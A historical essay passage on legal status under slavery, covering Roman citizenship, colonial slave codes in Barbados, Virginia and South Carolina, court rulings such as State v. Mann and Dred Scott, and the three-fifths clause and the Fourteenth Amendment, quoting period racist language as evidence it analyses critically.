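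Lavan acknowledges that the percentages depend on his own judgement of what is plausible. But where he had to simplify, he chose assumptions that exaggerated the number of citizens or widened the range of results, which makes the upper limit more persuasive than the lower one. His paper *The army and the spread of Roman citizenship* estimates that 0.9 to 1.6 million soldiers and children gained citizenship through service over two centuries, fewer than earlier studies estimated. Lavan (2021), in *Quantifying the spread of Roman citizenship in the province of Asia*, finds that the proportion of citizens may have levelled off or even fallen in many cities there during the second century. The spread of citizenship seems to have been slowing, so it is hard to see the edict as its natural end.

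New citizens gained protection against summary violence by officials and the right to appeal a death sentence. The edict did not free slaves, and owners could still create Junian Latins.

### Rank and punishment

By then Roman judges also divided free people into two ranks. The *honestiores*, or more honourable, included senators, knights, town councillors and probably army veterans. Everyone else belonged to the *humiliores*, or humbler. For the same crime, a court might banish one of the *honestiores* but send one of the *humiliores* to the mines or the wild beasts.

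The two scales of punishment were already developing before everyone had become a citizen, which counts against the idea that the elite created them because they needed a new way to stand above the rest. Garnsey (1970), in *Social status and legal privilege in the Roman Empire*, places an important stage in their development under Hadrian, who ruled from 117 to 138. In a ruling on people who moved boundary stones, which Sherk (2010) translates in *Society in the Roman World*, Hadrian based the penalty on the offender's status and motive. Men of higher rank faced banishment, while those who had done the work on someone else's behalf faced a beating and two years of forced labour.

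The attitude was older than the ruling. *Social Status, Legal Status and Legal Privilege* (Taylor, 2016) discusses a letter from the early second century in which the senator Pliny praised a provincial governor for respecting differences of rank when he judged cases. Pliny thought nothing was more unequal than treating people of different ranks equally.

In a more careful version of the replacement theory, the privileges of the *honestiores* gradually displaced those of citizens during the second century, before Caracalla extended citizenship. Its supporters note that the surviving law books discuss criminal penalties in terms of rank and hardly mention whether an offender was a citizen. Lavan thinks this proves little, because the compilers worked in the fifth and sixth centuries and kept what was useful in their own time, when rules about non-citizens had been obsolete for generations.

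He adds that citizenship and higher rank gave different protections. Citizenship protected people from arbitrary violence before conviction and let them appeal, but it had never exempted a convicted citizen from the ordinary penalty. Higher rank reduced the penalty. A man could have either privilege without the other, and the two rankings existed side by side for most of a century. Caracalla's edict of 212 made almost all free people citizens but left the distinction of rank in place. A Syrian farmer who became a citizen that year could appeal against a death sentence, but if he lost he still faced the punishments reserved for the humble. The town councillors who were exempt from those punishments made up only 1 or 2 per cent of the free population.

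### Justinian's reform

Junian Latin status lasted more than three hundred years after Caracalla. Justinian abolished it in 531, a year after he abolished the *dediticii*, the lowest class of freed slaves. He also repealed the limit on freeing slaves by will. In his textbook for law students, *The Institutes of Justinian* (2009 edition), he explained that the class of *dediticii* had long been out of use and that Latins had become rare. He thought it wrong that Latins should lose their liberty at the moment they died. After these reforms, a freed slave became a citizen whatever their age, the owner's title or the method of manumission, and patrons lost the right to take a Latin's whole estate. Slavery remained lawful, and two years later Justinian's lawyers included the rules on the peculium in the *Digest*.

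## The slave codes of English America

English common law had no rules for slavery when English colonists began buying Africans in the Caribbean and on the North American mainland. Colonial assemblies wrote the rules one statute at a time, often to settle a legal doubt or in response to a scare. Unlike the Romans, they made race a legal test of who could be a slave, and they continued to impose legal distinctions based on race on people who had been freed.

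### Barbados, 1661

Barbados was the first English colony to pass a comprehensive slave code. Humphrey Walrond, the governor, drafted it with his council. According to Slavery, Law, and Power's *The Barbados Code*, the first assembly that saw the draft refused to approve it. Walrond dismissed that assembly and called another, which passed the code in 1661. The surviving copies date from 1667, after two amendments, so the exact wording of the 1661 code is uncertain.

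In the text in Slavery and Freedom Laws' *Barbados 1661*, the lawmakers began by admitting that English law offered no guidance on governing slaves. They described Africans as a "heathenish" and "brutish" people, and promised to protect them from cruel owners as they protected "many other goods and chattles", and somewhat further because Africans were also men.

The code gave slaves little of that further protection. If a slave died or lost a limb while an owner was punishing him, nobody was legally liable. An owner who killed his own slave out of deliberate cruelty paid the treasury 3,000 pounds of sugar. A landowner paid the same fine for keeping fewer than one Christian servant for every twenty acres, a rule meant to prevent Africans from overwhelming the colonists. Someone who killed another man's slave paid more, because he owed the owner double the slave's value as well as a fine. A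 poor farmer who killed a slave he caught stealing from him at night owed nothing.

No one could collect anything on a slave's behalf when an owner was fined for killing that slave, and the size of the fine suggests that lawmakers did not value the protection highly. The fine might still count as a right of the slave, since the owner paid it.

The codes held slaves responsible for crimes. Two justices and three landowners tried slaves accused of murder, burglary or arson, and could have them executed at once. The lawmakers denied them a jury of twelve, saying that "brutish slaves" did not deserve one. If a slave stole or damaged something, his owner had to pay for it or give him to the victim permanently. When the authorities executed rebels, they compensated the owners from public funds, so that no owner would hide a conspirator to protect his investment.

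A slave who caught a runaway missing for about a year was also owed a reward of 500 pounds of sugar. Anyone who cheated him of it forfeited 3,000 pounds, and the slave's owner had to spend a third of that on clothes for him, with a red rose on the right arm to mark his good service.

In the same year, the assembly passed a separate code for indentured servants, who worked for a fixed number of years. South Carolina, Jamaica and several smaller islands later drew on the slave code.

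### Virginia closes the ways out

Africans had lived in Virginia for four decades before its assembly settled who was a slave. In 1655 a county court ordered a Black man to return to the service of Anthony Johnson, a Black landowner who claimed him for life. The next year Elizabeth Key, the daughter of an enslaved woman and an English colonist, won her freedom. She argued that her father was free, that she was a baptised Christian, and that her father had arranged for her to serve only a fixed term. A committee of the assembly agreed that under common law the child of a free man ought to be free.

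Within about ten years the assembly had removed her two general arguments. In 1662 it resolved "doubts" about the children of Englishmen and Black women by ruling that every child born in the colony would be slave or free according to the mother's condition. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Negro womens children to serve according to the condition of the mother* (2020) notes that this reversed the usual common-law presumption and let owners add to their workforce through births. An Englishman who had a child with a woman he owned now owned the child too. The same act doubled the fine for Christians who had sex outside marriage with Black men or women.

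Maryland's lawmakers adopted a different rule from Virginia's. Their act, printed in the Maryland State Archives' *Proceedings and Acts of the General Assembly, October 1678-November 1683*, made children slaves "as theire fathers were". This wording was closer to common law, but it left the status of children with English fathers and enslaved mothers in doubt.

In 1667 Virginia's assembly ruled that baptism did not free a slave, according to the text in the American Social History Project's *Colonial Virginia Laws on Slavery and Servitude (1639-1705)*. The assembly explained that owners who no longer feared losing their slaves would be more willing to let them become Christians. The Maryland State Archives' *Proceedings and Acts of the General Assembly, April 1666-June 1676* contains a similar act.

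This decision weakened the colonists' main justification. If Africans were slaves because they were heathens, a convert should have gone free. Being a heathen is a condition in Waldron's sense, since a person can leave it. Virginia's lawmakers kept religion in the definition for some time, but tied it to where people had come from and what their parents had been, which no one could change. In 1682, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *An act to repeale a former law makeing Indians and others ffree* (2020), they provided that conversion after arrival made no difference, and that Indians whom other Indians sold to the colonists were slaves too.

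Another act, in 1669, ruled that it was not a felony if a slave who resisted died under the owner's "correction". The Nabb Research Center's *Laws and Legislation Related to Slavery and Free Blacks* summarises the assembly's reasoning that murder requires malice, and no one could presume that a man would maliciously destroy his own property. The act therefore protected owners in the cases where their interest in preserving a valuable worker had failed to prevent a death.

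### The code of 1705

Virginia's assembly gathered these rules into a single code in 1705, which Encyclopedia Virginia reproduces, with some omissions, as *An act concerning Servants and Slaves*. Under the code, everyone brought into the colony who had not been a Christian in their native country was a slave, even if they later converted to Christianity. The assembly made exceptions for Turks and Moors whose rulers were on friendly terms with the queen, and for people who could prove they had been free in a Christian country. The children of enslaved women were slaves, even if they were baptised and their families had been Christian for generations.

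Servants and slaves often did the same work, but the code separated them sharply. A servant could complain to a justice about food, clothing or beatings, and if the master ignored the court's order, the court could sell the servant's remaining time to someone else. Slaves had no such right. A master who whipped a "christian white servant" naked without a justice's permission owed the servant forty shillings. Virginia owners also could not lawfully let their slaves keep horses, cattle or hogs. The assembly ordered churchwardens to seize these animals and sell them for the benefit of the parish. Roman owners, by contrast, had often found it useful to let slaves build up a peculium.

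The law now also treated free people differently by race. No Black, mulatto or Indian person, "although christians", could buy a white Christian servant. Anyone who was Black, mulatto or Indian, "bond or free", received thirty lashes for raising a hand against a Christian who was none of these, and the accuser's oath was enough to prove the offense. A white person who married a Black or mulatto person went to prison for six months.

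Religion still affected legal standing, as the same clause about buying servants also barred Jews and Muslims. But baptism no longer gave a Black Christian the same standing as a white one.

Parish clerks had to read the code aloud at church doors twice a year, so that nobody could plead ignorance. In a separate act of the same year, listed in the Virginia Center for Digital History's *Virginia Laws on Slavery and Servitude*, the assembly classed slaves as real estate, the category for land. *Chattel* (Wilson 2021) traces how colonists fitted human beings into English law, which divided property into land and movable goods. The classification affected who inherited a slave, but not whether the slave had any say.

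### South Carolina after the Stono rising

In September 1739 a group of slaves near the Stono River in South Carolina took weapons and marched south, probably hoping to reach Spanish Florida, where the governor offered freedom to runaways. About 20 white people and at least 100 slaves died, according to *The South Carolina Slave Code, 1740*, which also notes that slaves outnumbered white colonists two to one.

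The assembly passed a new code the following year. Its preamble, transcribed in *An Act for the Better Ordering and Governing Negroes and Other Slaves* (2016), states that people "commonly called Negroes, Indians, mulattoes and mustizoes" in the king's American plantations had been deemed absolute slaves, and that lawmakers ought to fix the extent of their owners' power. It gives no religious reason for slavery. The judge John Belton O'Neall later wrote in *Negro Law of South Carolina* (1848) that under the code all Black people and Indians were slaves, except those already free and free Indians at peace with the colony, that children took their mother's status, and that slaves were "chattels personal", or movable goods. Courts held that a person's colour was evidence of slavery unless someone proved otherwise.

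Because the law presumed that a Black person was a slave, a Black person in a suit for freedom had to prove that they were free, while a white claimant could rely on the person's appearance. The assembly allowed someone to sue on behalf of a person held as a slave, but put the burden of proof on the side seeking freedom.

The code also set limits on owners. It capped working hours at fifteen a day in summer and fourteen in winter, and fined anyone who killed a slave £700 for wilful murder or £350 for killing in sudden anger. These penalties were heavier than those in Barbados, though still only fines. The assembly also made it an offence to teach a slave to write. South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Slave Codes* notes that the code remained the basis of slave law in the state until 1865 and influenced other southern colonies and states. It adds that slaves and owners continued to bargain over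 daily life, and that slaves moved about more freely than many planters liked, so the code's text is a poor guide to how strictly it was enforced.

### A person when accused

By the nineteenth century, southern judges had to apply these statutes alongside criminal law, the law of wills and a federal constitution. Under the law they inherited, an enslaved person could be guilty of murder but could not own property, and the judges tried to explain how both could be true.

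In 1829 John Mann, who had hired an enslaved woman named Lydia from her owner in North Carolina, whipped her for a minor offence. She ran, and he shot and wounded her. A jury convicted him of battery. Murray's *State v. Mann* recounts the appeal to the state's supreme court, where Judge Thomas Ruffin overturned the verdict.

Ruffin first held that a hirer had the same authority as an owner, since both needed it to get the slave's work. He then rejected the prosecution's comparison with parents, tutors and the masters of apprentices, whom courts could punish for excessive force. He reasoned that a parent corrects a child for the child's own good, and that the child will grow up to be free. A slave, he argued, works for someone else's profit and knows it, so neither moral instruction nor self-interest can secure obedience, and only uncontrolled power over the body can. The master's power, he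 wrote, "must be absolute to render the submission of the slave perfect". Ruffin admitted that everyone must reject this as a moral principle, but said that judges could not change it while slavery lasted.

No statute had given owners immunity from prosecution for battery of their slaves. Ruffin derived that immunity from the purpose of slavery, as Waldron's account of status would predict.

Ruffin's argument in *State v. Mann* depended on the premise that courts could not limit an owner's power without destroying it, but North Carolina's own law counts against that. In *State v. Reed* (1823), a judge of the North Carolina Supreme Court dismissed the examples of ancient Rome and modern Turkey and challenged anyone to show him the law that put a slave's life at the owner's disposal. In 1839 Ruffin upheld the death sentence of an owner who had tortured his own slave to death, and slavery in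 the state survived that limit. According to Legal History Blog's *Greene on New Evidence on Old Case* (2009), the opinion in *Mann* became better known among abolitionists than in the South. Harriet Beecher Stowe, who wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, admired its clarity and was horrified by what it decided.

Thirty years later the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Virginia had to decide whether a slave was a "person". An enslaved woman named Amy had stolen a letter from a post office, and the statute set a prison term of two to ten years for "any person" who did so. Her owner, Samuel Hairston, stood to lose years of her labour if she went to prison, and his lawyer, John Howard, argued that she was not a person. According to the report of the arguments in *United States v. Amy*, Howard thought she ought to be "whipped, and sent about her business".

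Howard made three main arguments. The statute sometimes imposed fines, which a slave without property could not pay. The Constitution guaranteed trial by jury, traditionally a jury of one's peers, so Amy would need a jury of twelve slaves. And if the government imprisoned her, it would be taking Hairston's property for public use without paying him. The prosecutor, John Gregory, replied that the plainest way he could prove Amy was a person was to ask the judges to look at her.

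In *United States v. Amy*, Chief Justice Roger Taney refused the motion for a new trial. He pointed out that the Constitution called slaves "persons" in the clauses on the slave trade, runaways and representation in Congress. He also thought that exempting slaves would invite criminals to train them to rob the mail, since a slave could not testify against the person behind the theft. He reasoned that the government had to compensate an owner when it took a slave to use as a labourer, but not when it punished a slave for a crime, because punishment was not a use of property. Taney wrote that the slave "is a person, and also property", so the owner had property rights in the slave, who still had a person's duty to obey the law.

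The Federal Judicial Center's *Chief Justice Roger Brooke Taney, United States v. Amy (1859)* describes a legal system in which the slave had the obligations and only the slaveholder had the rights. Amy was sentenced to federal prison because the law counted her as a "person", but that status did not allow her to sue anyone.

Judges also disagreed about whether the word "person" in a statute included slaves by default. Taney presumed that "person" in a federal statute included them unless there was a reason to exclude them. Ten years earlier, in a case summarised in Auburn University's *The Alabama Supreme Court on Slaves*, an Alabama judge had presumed that general laws about persons excluded slaves unless the legislature named them. That case concerned Milly Walker, who said that she was free. The court presumed that she was a slave and refused to let her use habeas corpus, the usual remedy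 for unlawful detention, because that would deprive her supposed owner of a jury trial.

Alabama's supreme court gave the fullest defence of the double standard in 1861. An owner had left instructions in his will for his executor to take his slaves to a free state or to Liberia, the West African republic that American colonisation societies had founded, whichever they preferred. The court held the gift void because the slaves would have to choose. Judge Walker, in *Creswell's Executor v. Walker*, reasoned in steps:

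1. A choice that completes a gift or changes who owns property is a civil act, an exercise of legal power like making a contract.
2. Slaves have no capacity for civil acts. In these matters they are "things, not persons".
3. An owner cannot grant that capacity to someone who is still a slave, because the law recognises only absolute freedom and absolute slavery.
4. The slaves therefore cannot make the choice on which the gift depends, and they pass to the heirs.

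Courts in six other southern states had upheld gifts of this kind, but Walker said nearly all of them had assumed the point without arguing it, and he followed a recent Virginia decision instead. Thomas Cobb, a Georgia lawyer who had written a treatise on slavery, had objected that the law could not punish slaves for crimes and also hold that they had no will. Walker answered that Cobb had missed an obvious distinction: slaves could commit crimes because they were rational human beings, but they could not perform civil acts while they were slaves.

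Cobb had the stronger argument, since someone who can form the intent to kill can also choose Ohio over Liberia. Walker conceded that slaves had this mental capacity and based their civil disability on public policy. His claim that the law allowed no "middle state" is also hard to reconcile with his own list of what Alabama gave slaves: a jury trial for serious offences, protection against cruel punishment, a right to food and care in old age, and the power to sue for their freedom, which is a civil act by any ordinary standard.

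### The shrinking middle tier

Free Black people in the South lived between slavery and full standing. In 1668 Virginia's assembly ruled that freed Black women must still pay a tax from which English women were exempt, on the grounds that freedom did not entitle them to all the exemptions of the English (CSULB, *Virginia Slave and Indenture Laws*).

Virginia then made it harder to free slaves. In 1691 the assembly barred owners from freeing a slave unless they paid to send the person out of the colony within six months. It complained that free Black people sheltered runaways, received stolen goods and became a public expense in old age. A 1723 act, printed by Encyclopedia Virginia as *An Act directing the trial of Slaves, committing capital crimes*, allowed manumission only for "meritorious services" that the governor and council had approved. It also took the vote from free Black men.

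Richard West, a lawyer for the British government, objected that he could not see why one free man should be treated worse than another because of his complexion. When officials in London finally asked for an explanation, Governor William Gooch replied that the assembly had wanted to fix a "perpetual brand" on free Black people, which he thought would teach them that a distinction ought to remain between them and the descendants of the English. He also cited practical reasons, including fear of conspiracies, but the distinction was an aim in its own right, and a Black landowner born free threatened it as much as one who had been freed.

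In 1782 Virginia again allowed owners to free slaves by will or deed, and the free Black population grew to nearly 13,000 in 1790 and more than 30,000 in 1810. The legislature reacted in 1806 by requiring anyone freed from then on to leave the state within twelve months. Local officials could sell those who stayed back into slavery. Some petitioned for permission to remain, often because a husband, wife or child was still enslaved nearby.

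In 1856 Virginia's legislature allowed free Black adults to choose a master and become slaves. Two years later, in the case that Walker followed in Alabama, Virginia's highest court held that slaves lacked the capacity to choose freedom, so a Black person in Virginia could legally choose to enter slavery but not to leave it.

### Virginia, Louisiana and Cuba

In *Becoming Free, Becoming Black* (2020), de la Fuente and Gross argue that the law of freedom, more than the law of slavery, determined what it meant to be Black in Virginia, Louisiana and Cuba. All three societies enslaved Africans, but they differed in how easily slaves could become free and in what the law let free people of colour do.

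In the seventeenth century, an enterprising man of African descent in either Virginia or Cuba could buy his freedom with a tobacco crop or a white servant, without any official's approval, according to de la Fuente and Gross's *Inventing Freedom*. By the early eighteenth century, white Virginians and the French settlers of Louisiana had begun to restrict the practice, but Cuba's colonists had not. The Spanish law they brought with them let them draw racial distinctions early, but under it manumission and suits for freedom were so well established that abolishing them was unthinkable. *The "Inconvenience" of Black Freedom*, a chapter of the book, identifies marriage between white and Black people as the other area in which Cuba diverged.

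In census counts, about 41 per cent of Cubans of African descent were free in 1774. In 1860 the share was still more than a third, even after planters had imported hundreds of thousands more slaves, compared with about 11 per cent in Virginia and 5 per cent in Louisiana. These figures show how large a free community each legal system had allowed to form. They are not rates of manumission, since free families also grew by having children and the arrival of more slaves lowered the free share.

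The size of the free Black population limited what lawmakers could do next. Cuba's government could not realistically expel the third of its Black population that was free, and free Cubans of colour kept a place in civic life and went on marrying across racial lines. In 1842 the colony wrote into its slave code the customary right of *coartación*, by which a slave bought freedom in instalments at a fixed price. By then, lawmakers in Virginia and Louisiana had reserved citizenship for white people.

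Three societies are too few to isolate one cause, and these three also differed in religion, crops and the number of white settlers. Louisiana is a useful further case because its rulers changed while its location stayed the same. Spain took over from France in the 1760s and gave enslaved people the right to buy their freedom, and free communities grew quickly. American legislators removed that right after 1803 and banned manumission in 1857.

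Even then, enslaved people found gaps in the law. Under Louisiana's civil code, an owner who had let a slave live as free for ten years could not reclaim her. De la Fuente and Gross describe a woman named Eulalie who relied on this rule. The judges could not agree whether she was a free woman or only a slave whom nobody could recapture, but she and her children stayed in Louisiana as free people.

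Slavery grew in Cuba even though slaves there could buy their freedom. The number of slaves rose from about 44,000 in 1774 to roughly 370,000 in the early 1860s, and slavery lasted until 1886, two decades longer than in the United States. An owner could sell a woman her freedom and use the money to buy someone newly arrived from Africa. But because many people had passed from slavery to freedom, Black skin was weaker evidence that someone was a slave, which changed the position of free Black people.

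### Dred Scott

The last question about the middle tier in the United States was whether free Black people could be citizens. Dred Scott, an enslaved man in Missouri, sued for his freedom because his owner, an army surgeon, had taken him to live in Illinois and a federal territory, both of which banned slavery. He sued in federal court under its power to hear disputes between citizens of different states, so he had to be a citizen of Missouri.

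On 6 March 1857 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Scott in *Dred Scott v. John F. A. Sandford*. Taney wrote the main opinion, two years before he called Amy a person. He held that no descendant of African slaves, even if free, could be a citizen of the United States. When Americans adopted the Constitution, he wrote, white people had long regarded Black people as having "no rights which the white man was bound to respect", so the framers could not have meant to include them as citizens. The court also held that Congress had no power to ban slavery in the territories.

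Justice Benjamin Curtis disputed Taney's history in his dissent. Free Black men could vote in five states when those states ratified the Constitution, so some of them were among the people who adopted it. Taney answered that a state could give a man rights within its own borders without making him a citizen of the nation. This could explain how a Black voter lacked national citizenship, but not why the framers, who knew that such voters existed, must have intended to exclude them.

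The Dred Scott ruling did not reduce free Black people to the position of slaves. In the Amy case Howard, arguing for a slaveholder, used Dred Scott as his main authority and still listed free Black people with foreigners, among those who had legal rights and obligations of their own. But the ruling meant that the descendants of slaves could not become citizens as foreigners could, however many generations their families had been free. Only a constitutional change could undo that. After the Civil War, the Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery in 1865, and in 1868 the Fourteenth gave citizenship to everyone born in the country and subject to its jurisdiction.

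## The three-fifths clause and citizenship after abolition

When Taney ruled that Amy, the enslaved woman who stole a letter, was a "person", one of the clauses he relied on was the rule for sharing out seats in the House of Representatives. Each state received seats in proportion to its free population plus "three fifths of all other Persons", meaning slaves, and Congress divided any direct tax among the states by the same totals. The delegates who most wanted to protect slavery asked for slaves to count in full and northern delegates resisted, although many people now read the clause as a statement that a slave was worth three fifths of a human being.

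### A ratio for taxes

Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, Congress could only ask the states for money, in proportion to the value of their land. In March 1783 a committee suggested using population instead. This gave Southern members a reason to want fewer slaves counted, since a smaller population would reduce the amount their states were asked to pay.

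*Elliot's Debates, Volume 5* prints notes of the argument on 28 March. The committee proposed to count two slaves as one free person. Members from Massachusetts and Connecticut wanted four slaves to count as three. Carroll of Maryland suggested four to one, and Rutledge of South Carolina said he would accept two to one but thought three to one fairer. They were arguing about how much taxable wealth a slave produced. Those who wanted a high rate said slaves cost little to feed and clothe. Their opponents answered that slaves had no interest in their own labour and so did as little as possible.

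Madison then proposed five to three as a compromise. Congress accepted the ratio, dropped it the same day and restored it on 1 April by a vote of eight states to one, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Amendment to Share Expenses According to Population* (2024). Madison explained that both sides had given up hope of getting a better rate. Changing the Articles required the consent of all thirteen states, and New World Encyclopedia's *Three-fifths Compromise* names New Hampshire and New York as the two that refused.

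### A ratio for power

Four years later, at the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia, James Wilson of Pennsylvania proposed using the same ratio to allot seats in Congress, arguing that eleven states had already agreed to it for taxes. According to notes excerpted in Teaching American History's *The Three Fifths Clause*, Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts objected that if Black people were property in the South, they had no better claim to be counted than the cattle and horses of the North.

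Both sides had reversed their positions since 1783. On 11 July Pierce Butler and General Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina moved to strike out "three-fifths" and count slaves equally with white people. Butler said that a slave in South Carolina produced as much as a free man in Massachusetts, and that a government set up mainly to protect property should count that wealth in full. Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts recalled that southern members had argued in 1783 that slaves were worth much less than free workers. Hugh Williamson of North Carolina replied that New Englanders had then argued for equality. Only Delaware, South Carolina and Georgia voted for the full count, according to Madison's notes in Teaching American History's *The Three-Fifths Clause Revisited*.

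Wilson admitted that he could not see the principle behind three fifths. He argued that if slaves were counted as citizens, they should count equally, and if they were counted as property, other property should count too. Gouverneur Morris, also of Pennsylvania, said he had to do an injustice either to the southern states or to human nature. He chose to do it to the southern states, because giving them extra seats for slaves would encourage the slave trade. The delegates then rejected the ratio by six states to four, with South Carolina voting against it, presumably because it wanted a higher one.

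The next day William Davie of North Carolina announced that his state would never join a union that counted slaves at less than three fifths. To make the ratio less offensive to northern voters, Wilson proposed that the Constitution tie representation to direct taxation and apply the ratio to the tax, so that slaves would count toward seats only indirectly. South Carolina's delegates tried once more for a full count of slaves and lost by eight states to two. The compromise then passed by six states to two, with two divided, according to Madison's *Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*. On 13 July Butler said the southern states wanted security "that their negroes may not be taken from them".

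### How the clause worked

Suppose a state has 300,000 free people and 200,000 slaves, and Congress allots one House seat for every 30,000 people counted. Each state casts one vote for president in the Electoral College for each of its House seats, plus two for its senators.

| Rule for counting slaves | People counted | House seats | Electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 300,000 | 10 | 12 |
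| Three fifths | 420,000 | 14 | 16 |
| In full | 500,000 | 16 | 18 |

Under the three-fifths clause, a state with 300,000 free people and 200,000 slaves had as many House seats as a state with 420,000 free people and no slaves. At one seat per 30,000 people, the slaves added four seats. They could not vote, so the four extra members answered to voters who owned slaves or lived among slaveholders. A smaller fraction would have been politically better for the slaves, and zero would have been best.

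People at the time also calculated how much representation states would gain from their slaves. A critic whose January 1788 essay appears in the University of Chicago Press's *Article 1, Section 2, Clause 3* calculated that 50,000 slaves "having neither liberty or property" would bring their state one representative. A supporter of the Constitution argued for it by telling Virginians that their slaves would give them "five votes and a half" in the House.

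Nathaniel Green, a historian of early American politics, quotes that appeal in Commonplace's *Not "Three-Fifths of a Person"*. He found nobody in 1787 or 1788 who described the clause as making a slave three fifths of a person. People at the time spoke of a ratio of five slaves to three free people. Slaveholders had reason to insist that slaves were fully human, because otherwise there was no ground for counting them but not oxen. The wording of the clause supports Green, because it distinguished people by freedom, not colour. A free Black farmer in Virginia counted as one person, like his white neighbour.

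The fraction determined how much power slaveholding states would get, so a larger one would have made the slaves' position worse. The popular reading does have some basis, though. The ratio began as an estimate of how much less a slave's labour was worth than a free person's, and one southern supporter of the Constitution justified it by saying that slaves' "natural forces" were inferior to those of white people. Both sides showed contempt for Black people throughout the debate.

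### Madison's defence

Madison defended the clause in February 1788 in a newspaper essay, *Federalist 54*, which Teaching American History reproduces in full. He attributed the argument to an imaginary southerner who, like Taney in Amy's case some seventy years later, said the law made a slave both a person and property. The southerner argued that the Constitution was therefore only following the law when it counted a slave as a mixture of the two.

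The obvious objection was that southern states gave slaves no weight in their own elections and so could hardly demand it in federal ones. Madison's southerner replied that the Constitution counted inhabitants but let each state decide which of them could vote. Every state denied the vote to some of the people counted. On that principle, he argued, slaves should count in full, and the South was being moderate in accepting less.

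He also defended the clause on the ground that governments protect property as well as people, so a richer state deserved more seats. Madison himself thought the reasoning "a little strained in some points" but accepted the result. He saw a practical advantage in using the same number for seats and taxes, because a state that exaggerated its population to gain seats would also raise its tax bill.

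That last safeguard was weak because, before the Civil War, Congress levied direct taxes only in 1798 and around the War of 1812. The slave states kept their extra seats throughout but rarely paid the extra tax. The gap between being counted and being able to vote outlasted slavery. Madison's southerner conceded that if the law ever restored the slaves' rights, nobody could refuse them an equal share of representation. After 1865 Black southerners counted equally toward representation, but their states still decided who could vote.

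### Seats, elections and close votes

After the first census, the six slave states from Maryland southward had 47 of the 105 seats in the House, about 14 more than if only free people had been counted at the same rate. In 1833 the slave states had 98 of 240 seats, about 25 more than they would have had on that basis.

In the presidential election of 1800, Thomas Jefferson won 73 electoral votes and John Adams 65. Historians commonly estimate that about twelve of Jefferson's votes and about two of Adams's came from counting slaves. Without those votes, Adams would have won 63 to 61. Adams's party, the Federalists, complained about this at the time, and Garry Wills based a 2003 book on it.

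Historians who doubt that Jefferson owed his victory in 1800 to the three-fifths clause point to Pennsylvania. Federalists in the state senate blocked a popular vote for electors and forced a deal that split the state's electors eight to seven, although Jefferson's party had recently been winning elections there. Had all fifteen electors gone to Jefferson, he would have won even without the slave count. The calculation that he would have lost without that count is correct, but it adjusts for only one of the election's distortions.

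Leonard Richards, who wrote a history of slaveholders' power in Washington, argues that the extra seats slave states gained from the three-fifths clause decided several laws. In 1820 the House gave up its attempt to keep slavery out of Missouri by 90 votes to 87. In 1830 it passed the Indian Removal Act, which drove Native nations from the Southeast, by 102 to 97. In 1854 it opened Kansas and Nebraska to slavery by 113 to 100. Slave states held roughly twenty extra seats at each of these dates, more than the margin in any of these votes.

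This sort of calculation assumes that everyone else would have voted the same way in a differently composed House, but party managers who are three votes short usually try to win over three more members. It also treats counting only free people as the natural alternative, although Davie had said that North Carolina would walk out over such a rule. It is impossible to know whether he meant it, but the rule his side preferred would have given the South more seats. The safest conclusion is that the clause gave slaveholders a steady advantage in close contests, though it is hard to prove which contests it decided.

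New England Federalists, meeting at Hartford in 1814 and 1815, proposed an amendment to count only free people. But the states that gained from the three-fifths clause could easily block its repeal, because an amendment needed the approval of three quarters of the states.

### Freed and counted in full

The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery but still allowed forced labour as a punishment for crime. The three-fifths ratio no longer applied to anyone, so about 4 million formerly enslaved people were now counted in full. This added 1.6 million to the population used to allocate House seats to the former slave states. With one seat for about 127,000 people at the time, that meant around twelve more seats.

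After abolition, the count in the imaginary state above would rise from 420,000 to 500,000, and its seats in the House from 14 to 16. If only white men voted, the former slaveholders would gain those two seats despite having lost the war.

Southern legislatures elected only by white men met in late 1865 and soon passed laws known as the *Black Codes*. Mississippi's code gave freed people new rights to marry, sue and own goods, but barred them from renting farmland outside the towns. They had to show written proof of employment every January, and a worker who quit before his contract ended lost the wages he had already earned that year. Courts could fine an unemployed Black man as a vagrant and, if he could not pay, hire him out to whoever paid the fine. South Carolina required Black people to buy a costly licence for any trade other than farming or domestic service. Lawmakers had in effect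 created a new lesser status, with more rights than slaves had but far fewer than white citizens had. It resembled the position of free Black people before the war, with forced labour added.

Congress responded by passing the Civil Rights Act of 1866 over President Andrew Johnson's veto. The act gave Black citizens the same rights as white citizens to make contracts, own land, sue and testify. The Fourteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1868, put the principle in the Constitution, where a later majority in Congress could not repeal it. Its first section reversed the Dred Scott ruling on citizenship and forbade the states to deny any person the equal protection of the laws.

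Neither measure gave Black men the vote. Section 2 of the amendment tried to penalize states for refusing it. It counted "the whole number of persons in each State", but if a state denied the vote to any of its adult male citizens for reasons other than rebellion or crime, its count would fall by the proportion of those citizens it excluded.

Suppose the imaginary state of 500,000 people has 100,000 adult male citizens, 40,000 of them Black, and bars all 40,000 from voting.

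1. The state has denied the vote to 40 per cent of its adult male citizens.
2. Its count falls by 40 per cent, from 500,000 to 300,000.
3. At one seat for every 30,000 people, it gets 10 seats in place of 16.

Under Section 2 of the Fourteenth Amendment, white voters could either let Black men vote or lose six House seats. The drafters used the word "male" so that a state would lose no seats for barring women from voting.

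### A penalty nobody collected

Congress has never reduced a state's seats under Section 2 of the Fourteenth Amendment, partly because stronger measures soon seemed to make that penalty unnecessary. In 1867 Congress ordered the southern states to let Black men vote for new state governments, and the Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 banned states from denying the vote on account of race.

The penalty was also hard to calculate, because somebody had to count the men each state had barred and establish why. Officials tried to do this in the 1870 census, but those in charge distrusted the results, and Congress ignored them. The problem grew worse when states stopped mentioning race in their voting rules. Mississippi's 1890 constitution required voters to pay a poll tax and to read or interpret a section of the constitution to an official's satisfaction. A state could then say that it had denied nobody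 the vote and that some men had failed to qualify.

Only Congress could take seats from a state as a penalty for disfranchisement. It would have had to do so in the law that divided House seats among the states after each census, and southern members voted on that law. Around 1900 Edgar Crumpacker, a Republican from Indiana, proposed cutting the seats of states that had disfranchised Black voters, but Congress did not adopt his proposal. Northern states with literacy tests, such as Massachusetts and Connecticut, also stood to lose seats. In 1945 a federal appeals court rejected a Virginia man's claim that the state should lose seats because of its poll tax, ruling that the question was for Congress to decide.

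### From Jim Crow to the Voting Rights Act

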